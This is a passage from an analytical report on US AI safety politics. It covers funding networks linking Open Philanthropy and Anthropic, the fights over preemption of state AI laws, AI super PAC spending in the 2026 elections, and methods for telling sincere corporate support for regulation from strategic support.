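Politico's report is best known for its account of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Horizon paid the salaries of more than a dozen people working on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. American law allows this, and other organisations run similar programmes because Congress has few technical experts of its own.

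Three senators helping Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Blumenthal's office had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest because fellows might write laws on issues their backers had a stake in.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered that the programme did not pursue particular policies, choose fellows for their views on long-term risk or direct them to particular offices. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 had said the programme would consider candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". The same document said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. This suggests that the founders hoped for fellows who cared about catastrophic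 risk, but does not show that they required it.

Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow had worked on his plan for licensing AI developers. If the fellow did, OpenAI gained little from it, since the plan was stricter than what Altman had asked for.

Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, is a better example of campaigners influencing the same debate. On 19 April 2023, four weeks before Altman testified, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff members from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said that the proposal was not yet final and that funders could not influence RAND's recommendations. The proposal shows that licensing was not only OpenAI's idea, though OpenAI may have had its own uses for it.

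### People who change jobs

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded and used to run Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and once shared a home with her brother Dario. He was on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In 2024 he left Open Philanthropy's staff, partly because his marriage made his role in its funding decisions confusing, and joined a think tank. He stayed on Open Philanthropy's board at the time. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him.

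Jason Matheny founded CSET, worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and then became head of RAND. In September 2023, while he was recommending licences to Congress, he joined the trust that appoints some of Anthropic's directors. RAND called him a "financially disinterested trustee", and he left the trust that December to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Luke Muehlhauser, who managed Open Philanthropy's AI policy programme, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Open Philanthropy said he had no financial interest in the company.

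Campaigners also move between groups. Nathan Calvin worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and later joined Encode, another of the bill's sponsors. This makes the groups look less independent of each other, although it doesn't connect them to a company.

Sacks made a more partisan charge, quoted by the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026), that President Biden's AI staff went to Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. But Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) reports that Anthropic had also hired senior officials from Trump's first administration. Hiring from both parties looks more like an attempt to gain access to whoever is in power than a sign that one party has taken over the company.

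### Rules on conflicts of interest

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires people who investigate grants to list their close relationships and financial interests, and to update the list at least once a year. The organisation's lawyers may then tell the people who approve the grant about a conflict, ask for an independent review or remove the investigator from the case. Staff may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list, and Coefficient Giving discourages them from joining the boards of groups it funds.

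These rules are sensible for a grant-maker whose staff have friends running many of the organisations in the field. But they deal with conflicts between an employee's private interests and the employer's work, and critics are more worried about the employer's own interests. If much of the money behind Coefficient Giving's grants is in Anthropic shares, the organisation would have more to give away when Anthropic does well, even if every employee followed the rules.

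The think tanks mainly cite their editorial independence. CSET, whose largest donor was Open Philanthropy, said it kept complete discretion over its research and recommendations. The Center for a New American Security, which had also received grants, said it took no institutional positions on policy. Even a donor that respects this independence can influence the debate by choosing whom to fund.

### When campaigners oppose the companies

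One test of a group's independence is what it did when its stated views conflicted with a company's interests. Licensing is an early case. Alstott and Matheny wanted licences, as did Paul Scharre, a researcher whose work Open Philanthropy had funded. But Jack Clark of Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to their funder, wrote in June 2023 that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". OpenAI wanted licences at the time, so the campaigners' position suited one company with ties to Open Philanthropy but not another.

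The California bills also show both agreement and conflict between campaigners and companies. The sponsors of SB 1047 promoted a bill that included a new agency. Anthropic wanted the agency removed, and OpenAI opposed the whole bill. Encode and Anthropic both supported SB 53, but Calvin of Encode criticized Anthropic's draft federal bill when it leaked in October 2026. Encode has had worse relations with OpenAI. In October 2025 Calvin said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI, which suspected that Elon Musk was behind some of its critics. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode.

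Other groups want policies that no frontier developer could profit from. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the training of more powerful models. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, wants an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, which would presumably ruin the value of Anthropic's shares. The institute had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy by 2020, so taking Open Philanthropy's money does not guarantee a moderate position.

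Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, complained in 2023 that funders in effective altruism, the philanthropic movement behind much AI safety work, avoided public campaigns for a pause because they did not want to lose influence with the companies. Elmore has an interest in this claim, since PauseAI's American branch would benefit from such funding. If the complaint is accurate, dependence on these funders could weaken the movement even if no campaigner changed their mind, because groups that annoy the companies would lack the money to grow.

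Moskovitz now says that he and Tuna invested in Anthropic "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other frontier developer should slow down. His foundation could lose a lot of money if they did. He loses little by saying this until it affects what Anthropic does, but it would be odd for an investor who mainly wanted the share price to rise to say it in the week of a share sale.

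The sharpest breaks with the companies came in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. On 8 October Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urged safety-minded staff to quit. His non-profit, LawZero, had started the year before with money from several donors, including Open Philanthropy, but he evidently did not feel that this connection obliged him to spare Anthropic from criticism.

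Bass treats Coxon as another product of the same network, which makes his theory very hard to disprove. If campaigners who praise Anthropic and campaigners who condemn it are both working for its benefit, nothing a campaigner does could show independence. Public fear might conceivably help a company get the law it wants, but a call for its safety researchers to leave would also make it harder to hire, test its models and convince customers that it is careful.

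### How companies reach policymakers

Companies also have plenty of ways to influence a law without campaigners. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews, one of them with a group, in January and February 2024. They showed AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups in America and Europe a list of ways to influence policy, and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

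| Channel | Interviews that named it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as persuading officials that regulation would help China win | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics through funding and computing power | 10 |
| Managing information, usually by withholding it | 9 |
| Status, or deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
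| Influence on the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that regulatory barriers to entry were irrelevant "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". The compliance estimates suggest much the same.

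The numbers show how many experts thought a channel was important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The sample was small, and Wei and colleagues found some of the experts through people they knew. The study also had a tie to the network that Politico described, since Wei held a fellowship at RAND.

One former congressional staff member said of academic funding that a company can support people who already agree with it, "rather than paying them to change their view". This description also fits the campaigners well. Everyone involved can be sincere, and the funding still amplifies the argument the company prefers.

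### Who brings the evidence

American agencies usually ask for written comments before they make a rule. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined who supplies regulators with evidence in these comments. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies, and kept 2,664 after removing very short comments, duplicates and mass mailings. They used a language model to extract the citations. When they tested it on documents that people had marked by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on the type of citation.

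Companies cited less in their comments to regulators than other organisations did. In comments of the same length, civil society groups gave about 2.3 times as many citations as companies, and universities about 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at around eight times the companies' rate. Trade associations, which often speak for companies, gave about 1.7 times as many citations as companies did.

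Many organisations also cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters (5%) accounted for 55% of these self-citations. A regulator who reads several comments may therefore see the same organisation's research repeatedly. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society groups and ten were businesses.

Campaigners cite more sources than companies and often produce their own, which is some evidence that they do not simply repeat what companies tell them. But the civil society category includes groups of every kind, not just those worried about catastrophic risk, and the study did not record who had paid for the research. It also could not measure whether the citations influenced any rule. Companies may cite less in public because they can make their case in private meetings, which came up in 13 of Wei's interviews.

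### What dependence would change

The bootleggers and Baptists model applies even when the two groups keep apart, as they did in Sharp County, so it does not require proof that AI campaigners and AI companies share donors. Shared donors would indicate closer cooperation, nearer to the mode in which bootleggers support Baptists directly. They would not show that the campaigners are insincere, since people who take money from an interested party may still believe what they argue.

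In Shogren's model, the bootlegger pays the Baptist because he expects to profit from the rule. In this case, the money first came from the safety side. Open Philanthropy was already funding AI safety work in 2017, four years before Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. He resembles a temperance campaigner who bought shares in a distillery, hoping to make it more responsible, and whose church then came to rely on those shares for most of its income. The investment can't explain why Open Philanthropy first funded safety work, but it might affect which restrictions it supports now.

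A legislator should give endorsements from ten groups less weight if one donor funds most of them, because the donor may have chosen them for their views. Support from labour unions, child-safety campaigners and Economic Security California therefore adds more than support from another research group with the same funder would.

Independence from the companies matters most for groups that inspect them. These evaluators report on models and internal records that outsiders usually can't see, so the public has to take much of the report on trust, whereas anyone can check a campaigner's argument about a bill without knowing who paid for it. A law that gives evaluators official duties, as the FRONTIER Act would, therefore needs rules about who pays their fees and who funds their donors.

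## Do the opponents of safety laws form the same kind of coalition?

Opponents of safety laws form broadly the same kind of coalition. People who oppose these laws on principle campaign alongside companies and investors that would save money if a law failed. Yandle designed his model to explain why legislatures pass regulations, whereas opponents of a bill often want no law at all. But since 2025 their main aim has been preemption of state AI laws, which also takes a coalition to win.

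### Who opposes the laws, and why

The businesses opposing safety laws include Andreessen Horowitz and Meta, both of which fought SB 1047. Greg Brockman of OpenAI is one of the campaign's largest donors, although OpenAI welcomed two state laws after they passed. Most of these supporters would simply avoid a cost, which is worth less than what a bootlegger gains from a rule that shuts down his competitors. An exemption can give them more, because a law that spares open-weight models saves their developers money while rivals with private weights still have to comply.

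The principled case against safety laws begins with the freedom to experiment. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, argues in the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* that the internet grew quickly because companies could launch services without asking permission. He cites Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks people should be free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that the law should punish specific abuses. Laye counts roughly 100 AI measures that states adopted in 2025. A company that sells nationally must then either sell different versions in different places or build the strictest state's rules into every product, which in effect lets that state legislate for the whole country.

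Laye wants federal law to require the developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols, report critical incidents and protect whistleblowers. That is close to what California's SB 53 requires, so on frontier models he disagrees with many safety campaigners mainly about which government should write the law.

Defenders of open research argue that published weights let universities and small companies study and modify models without a large developer's consent. Some of them belong to the same organisation as companies that benefit. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and Oracle as well as non-profits, asked for open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047. A professor who wants to inspect a model and a company that wants to avoid liability can both ask for the same wording in a bill.

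Other opponents fear losing a race with China, since an American law could slow American developers without slowing Chinese ones. This is a serious argument against a licence that delays a model for months, but a weak one against a duty to publish a safety plan, which causes very little delay.

### The ten-year ban

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's budget legislation. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for the bill, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it. The Financial Times reported that June that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to approve a ban. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times.

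Senator Ted Cruz led the ban's supporters in the Senate. Woolf recounts that Republicans had enough seats to pass the bill without Democrats, but Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson rebelled. Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that would have shortened the ban to five years and added some exemptions. The deal collapsed after Steve Bannon and others complained to her office. Blackburn and the Democrat Maria Cantwell moved to remove the ban from the bill, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to one in July.

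That count exaggerates the opposition, because even Cruz voted to remove the ban once it was clearly going to fail. Still, governors, unions, religious conservatives and child-safety advocates had beaten some of the richest companies in the world. In Arkansas, by contrast, churches without liquor money usually lost. The defenders of state AI laws had some commercial allies, including the music industry, which wanted to keep a Tennessee law against AI imitations of artists' voices. But the defenders won mainly because enough Republican senators cared more about states' powers, or about the politics of the vote, than about a uniform market.

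### Later attempts at preemption

Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican lawmakers were circulating new language by November, this time to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. That month, Build American AI announced $10 million of advertising for a national AI policy. The group is the advocacy arm of a campaign network that Andreessen Horowitz's founders and Brockman fund. Congress left the language out of its annual defence bill.

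The president then acted without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) sets out the steps:

- **December 2025.** Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. States whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous" would also lose access to some federal broadband money.
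- **March 2026.** The White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- **July 2026.** The Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would give way wherever it conflicted with federal regulation.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, opposed each step and argued that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state law. An executive order can't repeal a statute, but the federal government can pressure a state by suing it or withholding money.

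Colorado shows how that pressure might work. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 law meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. EPIC said the replacement removed many safety and testing requirements. The company and the federal government were pushing in the same direction. But legislators had been trying to delay or narrow the law since 2025, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change.

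Free-market groups supported a more modest version of the campaign's goal. Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group founded by the industrialists Charles and David Koch, organised a coalition letter asking Congress to consider "targeted, temporary" preemption of certain state laws. One signatory, Alliance for the Future, argues in *Why We Signed the Coalition Letter on Federal AI Preemption* that conflicting state rules could become national standards before Congress has time to write better ones. It also argues that complicated rules favour large incumbents, who can afford the lawyers.

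The largest companies lobbied against having fifty sets of rules, though they should have been fairly content with them if the second reason is right. This suggests they expected to save more from a uniform, lenient standard than the confusion would cost their smaller competitors.

The first reason supports a short pause much better than the ban the House passed. A legislator who needs time to write national rules might need two or three years. A ten-year ban with no federal rules in its place would have let Congress do nothing until 2035. Yandle advised looking for bootleggers in details like this, since a company that wants no rules benefits from all ten years. But someone who sincerely thinks AI needs no special regulation would also like a long ban, so its length doesn't prove a commercial motive.

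In June 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In return, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would have had to undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

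The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, was narrower. Trahan's rewrite of 19 November leaves the states more power by proposing "floor preemption", under which a state law survives if it protects people more than the federal one. Somebody would have to decide which laws meet that test. Anthropic's draft bill also included preemption, so companies that oppose safety legislation aren't the only ones asking for it.

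As of early December 2026, Congress has passed no law that overrides state AI laws generally, and no court has ruled on the administration's legal theories. Democrats won control of Congress in November (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), but any bill they pass will need to survive a presidential veto. A Cato Institute article treats this as an opening for light-touch rules (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). For the next two years, each side can probably block the other's preferred statute. A stalemate would leave the state laws in force, which suits the safety campaigners better than the companies that want preemption.

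### Two campaign networks

The industry also spent heavily on elections. Woolf reports that Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Perplexity AI and Brockman were among those who pledged $200 million to two new super PACs in August 2025. A *super PAC* is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

One of the two was Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national standard. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to federal filings cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission.

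The other was Meta's own committee for California elections. Meta later added committees for other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company planned to spend $65 million that year, mostly on state politicians. The focus on state politicians makes sense for a company worried about state laws.

Public First, a rival network, started some months later and wants stronger safeguards. Its committee for Democrats is Jobs and Democracy, and its committee for Republicans is Defending Our Values. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more, including a donation of $20 million, to Public First Action, a non-profit associated with the network, on condition that the money is not spent on elections. The condition has limited effect, because when Anthropic pays for the group's other work, the group can spend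 more of its remaining money on candidates.

The cost of compliance paperwork can't explain donations this large. The highest of the earlier estimates was $815,500 a year for one company, which Andreessen's donation alone would cover for about thirty years. Leading the Future's donors presumably fear something costlier, such as liability or a government power to block releases, or they believe the principled arguments.

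### What the money bought

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, by the count of Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White. More than a quarter of it went on one person. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran in the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in New York City. These are the results in that race and four of the closer contests in November, mostly from Sataua's figures:

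| Contest | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, Republican, together with a committee that supports data centres | None listed | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | $590,428 for Aaron Flint, Republican | None listed | Flint lost |
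| Florida 25th District | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz, Democrat | $857,426 for Scott Singer, Republican | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts, Republican | Ricketts won |

Bores lost even though his supporters at Public First spent nearly twice as much as his opponents at Leading the Future. But Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated one author of a safety law without electing an opponent of such laws. It may still have frightened other legislators, which was the purpose of the 2024 cryptocurrency campaign that these networks modelled themselves on. Bores thought the spending had mostly drawn attention to the issue.

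The Florida race doesn't fit the claim that the safety movement works for the Democrats. The industry's network supported the Democrat there, and Public First spent more than three times as much on his Republican opponent.

After the primaries, Leading the Future became cautious. By 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and still held $34 million in cash. Sledge found only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told Sledge the committees had realised how much the public disliked AI. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" and beat her. In October Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

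White (2026) warns in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that cryptocurrency committees spread small sums across races their candidates were always going to win, then advertise their success. Their main network won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A high win rate would be equally weak evidence of influence for an AI committee that spends mostly in safe seats.

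The filings are also incomplete. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, notes that figures for direct spending on candidates exclude non-profits that can hide their donors. Leading the Future passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

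### Safety as an argument against regulation

So far, the companies opposing safety laws have borrowed arguments about innovation and competition, but they can also borrow arguments about safety. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies use safety research and protective technology to ward off binding rules.

They take their framework from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 described two ways of using computer code to reduce the burden of a law. *Avoidance* puts an activity outside the law's reach, while *change* influences what the law will be. Wu concentrated on avoidance, and his main example was file-sharing software that its developers had designed to avoid copyright law.

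Yew and Judge's examples of avoidance are encryption, training methods that leave data on users' devices, and artificial data. Companies present all three as ways to protect privacy or reduce bias, but can also use them to argue that data protection law no longer applies. In 2021 Google told European officials that the AI Act should prioritize such technologies. It said using them would make it difficult to show compliance with the Act's planned rules on datasets or to give regulators direct access to the data.

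Their account of change bears more directly on safety laws. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published voluntary frameworks in which a company promises stronger precautions if tests show that a model has reached some dangerous capability. The companies describe the tests as rigorous enough to support those promises. Yet when governments propose binding rules, they say that the science of testing is too young:

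- OpenAI told the US government in 2023 that methods for evaluating risk were "nascent", and suggested that officials help to develop them.
- In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic called the same immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Companies also pay for some of the research meant to make the science mature. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI contribute to a fund that gives grants to independent safety researchers. Yew and Judge compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2007 financial crash, which were paid by the banks whose bonds they rated.

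These documents are good evidence that companies made the arguments, since the companies wrote them, but weaker evidence that the arguments worked. Google asked for the AI Act to exclude open-source software, and the final text contains an exemption, but many people with no commercial interest had wanted one too. Yew and Judge also chose examples that illustrate their framework, much as Yandle's early followers did, and did not compare them with cases in which the same companies asked for binding rules. For example, OpenAI made its comment about immature tests in the same year that Altman asked for a licensing agency, and Anthropic later endorsed SB 53.

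The tests really are immature, as the Institute for Security and Technology found when it examined OpenAI's proposed federal law. A company can make a true statement because it is convenient. Yew and Judge accept something close to this, since they don't argue that the technologies fail to protect anyone or that the companies' descriptions of them are necessarily false. They are concerned with how the technologies affect regulation, regardless of anyone's intent.

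In *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society agrees that AI should be safe but urges people who care about its present harms not to campaign in the name of "AI safety". He fears that doing so will lead to a bureaucracy of technical audits that leaves the companies' mass collection of data unquestioned.

Andreessen said talk of danger would bring a law strict enough to protect a cartel. Yew and Judge think talk of safety can bring voluntary standards and little law. Both could be right about different companies or years. So a critic can't tell from a company's talk of safety whether it wants more regulation or less.

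### Profit on both sides

Anthropic pays for one campaign, and Andreessen and Horowitz pay for the other. If having a supporter who profits from it were enough to discredit a position, the cases for and against the RAISE Act would both fail, but New York had to choose between them.

Comparing how much each side spent doesn't help in judging the policies either. Public First spent more supporting Bores than Leading the Future spent opposing him, but that doesn't make his law worse. The law's merits depend on how likely frontier models are to cause a catastrophe and whether published safety plans and incident reports make one less likely. The merits of preemption depend on what conflicting state laws cost and how many harms states would prevent while Congress did nothing. Researchers can investigate these questions without knowing who paid for the advertisements.

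## How can sincere support be told from strategic support?

Legislators can judge most of a safety law without knowing why a company supports it. But developers know things about their own models that outsiders can't easily check, such as what an unreleased model can do. Legislators sometimes have to rely on what a company tells them about these things, and how much they should trust the company depends partly on its motives.

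Support for a rule is *sincere* if a company would give it even without commercial gain, and *strategic* if the company gives it because of the gain it expects. Telling them apart requires knowing what the company would have done if the rule had been unprofitable, which nobody can observe. When a rule both fits a company's beliefs and raises its profits, the company's support is weak evidence of its motive, because sincere and strategic companies would both support the rule.

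### How much an endorsement reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how little. Suppose there are 200 companies, half of them sincere and half strategic. If 90% of the sincere companies and 80% of the strategic ones would back a certain law, 170 companies back it, and 90 of those are sincere. So a company that backs the law has a 53% chance of being sincere, compared with 50% before anyone knew its position. In general:

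Chance of sincerity, given support = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × t)

Here p is the prior chance that a company is sincere, s is the share of sincere companies that would back the law, and t is the share of strategic companies that would back it.

A company's support for a law is much stronger evidence of sincerity if the law burdens only that company. Perhaps 70% of sincere companies would still support such a law, but only 10% of strategic ones. If a company was equally likely to be sincere or strategic, its support raises the chance that it is sincere from 50% to 88%. If backing the law also brings good publicity, 40% of strategic companies might accept the burden, and the chance falls to 64%.

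| Kind of law | Sincere companies that back it | Strategic companies that back it | Chance of sincerity if a company backs it | Chance of sincerity if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suits the company | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Burdens only its backer | 70% | 10% | 88% | 25% |
| Burdens only its backer but brings good publicity | 70% | 40% | 64% | 33% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. But they show that refusing to back a convenient law can be stronger evidence about a company's sincerity than backing it. In the first row, support raises the chance of sincerity by three percentage points and refusal lowers it by seventeen. Backing three convenient laws would raise the chance to only 59%, even if the company made each decision independently, which a company with one policy team rarely does.

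The conclusion also depends on the observer's initial view of the company, so two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still disagree. A critic who gave a company a 10% chance of being sincere would raise that to 44% after it backed the burdensome law, while an admirer who started at 90% would rise to 98%.

### Advice against a known bias

In *The value of biased information*, the political scientist Randall Calvert (1985) studied a related problem, in which a leader must rely on imperfect advisers. He showed that a rational leader may sometimes do best by listening to biased advisers, even if biased advice is no easier to get and isn't valued for its own sake.

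Suppose, for example, that a leader is considering a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. An enthusiastic adviser recommends 95% of good projects and 60% of bad ones. If the enthusiast says yes, the chance that the project is good rises only to 61%, but if the enthusiast says no, the chance that it is bad rises to 89%. A neutral adviser who is right 80% of the time would move the leader to 80% either way, so the enthusiast's "no" is stronger evidence than the neutral adviser's. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy, where an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a mistake.

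This test only works if the leader knows which way the adviser is biased. Andreessen Horowitz is an easy case because it is expected to oppose a licensing regime, so its endorsement of one would be informative. Anthropic is harder because Sacks thinks it wants strict rules that would shut out competitors, while Merchant thinks it wants lenient ones. If Anthropic asks for a strict rule, it is following its bias if Sacks is right and going against it if Merchant is right.

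*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal but poorly informed adviser, a better-informed but more biased expert, or both. As the expert's bias grows, the leader may first drop the loyal adviser, because that keeps the expert truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader drops the expert. Congress is in a similar position with AI companies, which know the most about frontier models and also have the most to gain or lose.

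A company's actions can be more convincing than its advice. A *costly signal* is an action that reveals a motive because someone without that motive would find it too expensive. Suppose delaying a model costs $1 billion. A sincere company values the added safety at $1.2 billion, while a strategic company cares only about the publicity, which it values at $300 million. Only the sincere company will delay. But if the publicity were worth $1.1 billion, both would delay, and an outsider would learn nothing about their motives, even though the delay would be just as expensive. So giving up a lot of money doesn't by itself show that a company is sincere.

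### Motives in climate lobbying

Political scientists have had the same trouble with climate policy, because some firms lobby for rules that raise their own costs. Kennard (2020) explained this with a model much like the two-firm market, except that the firms also offer campaign contributions to a policymaker before they compete. As in that market, a firm gains from a rule, and so supports it, only if the rule raises its rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as its own. At most one of the two firms can therefore gain.

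Kennard then looked at the cap-and-trade bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2009, which would have limited carbon emissions and let firms trade permits. The data covered 8,216 publicly traded American firms in 276 industries. A firm counted as a supporter if it had disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. To estimate how much the bill would hurt a firm's competitors, Kennard measured how many of them were in areas that relied heavily on coal for electricity, or in areas with coal reserves. A firm one standard deviation above the average on either measure was about 70% more likely than the base rate to lobby for the bill.

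This correlation across thousands of firms is good evidence that competition affects which firms support a rule, but it can't establish any one firm's motive. A firm may also have low costs because its managers cared about the climate and bought cleaner equipment years before. Its support would look strategic even though its managers' concern came first. Similarly, an AI company that voluntarily wrote a safety plan will find it easy to support a law requiring one.

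In *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, Meckling (2015) argues that a firm's strategy depends on how much pressure for regulation it perceives, as well as on whether a rule would help or hurt it. A firm that would lose from regulation can oppose it while the pressure is low, but once some rule looks unavoidable, the firm may hedge by proposing a cheaper one. A firm that would gain can support regulation or stay out of the debate. Meckling used these four strategies to study the making of Europe's emissions trading scheme and found that hedging was increasingly common.

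If pressure for regulation goes away, a firm that supported it only as a hedge should lose interest, while one that would profit from it should carry on. *Big Oil and Climate Regulation*, a 2020 article on eight oil companies, applied this test. During President Trump's first term, the federal government was rolling back 95 climate and environmental rules, by the New York Times's count. Yet ExxonMobil and Chevron urged Trump to stay in the Paris climate agreement. ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips also joined European companies in founding a group that wanted an American carbon tax starting at $40 a ton. ConocoPhillips gave $2 million to the campaign, and ExxonMobil, Shell and BP gave $1 million each.

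The article concludes that the companies' growing stake in natural gas explains their support for a moderate carbon tax better than hedging does. Gas burns cleaner than coal, so the tax would have moved customers from coal to gas. The evidence came from production figures, statements to investors and interviews with three managers at one company.

The companies may still have been partly hedging, though. European rules were getting stricter, and American cities were suing the companies over climate change. The proposed tax would have replaced all federal regulation of stationary sources of carbon, and the first version of the plan would also have protected the companies from climate lawsuits. Several AI companies have wanted a similar exchange, in which one federal rule replaces many others.

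Hedging and profiting from gas are both self-interested, so ruling out one doesn't show that a company was sincere. None of this research really tests for sincerity. It is more useful for distinguishing one strategic motive from another.

### Beliefs that came before the company

Six tests can help to distinguish sincere from strategic support among AI companies. They concern the conduct of a rule's supporters, whereas Yandle's clues were features of the rule itself. The simplest is whether a company's leaders held their beliefs before they had a commercial interest in them.

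In his 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. He thought the most likely danger was a machine that was indifferent to people rather than evil, and that might wipe them out while pursuing some other goal.

Altman's second post, which *Sam Altman's 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence* reprints in full, is more relevant to the laws. He asked the American government and all others to regulate the development of such machines. He wanted a new agency and suggested that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond some checkpoint, the law might require developers to work only on isolated computers, have a person step in before each round of self-improvement, and let third parties review parts of the code.

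That is close to what he told the Senate eight years later, when he asked for an agency, tests and independent audits. He did not mention licences in 2015, but the resemblance is strong evidence that he didn't invent the request to protect GPT-4.

However, Altman soon had a stake in AI development himself. On 25 May 2015 he emailed Musk to suggest an AI project run by Y Combinator. He wrote that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to build it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). He had also written in the second post that ideal regulation would slow down "the bad guys" and speed up "the good guys", a group in which he presumably included his own project.

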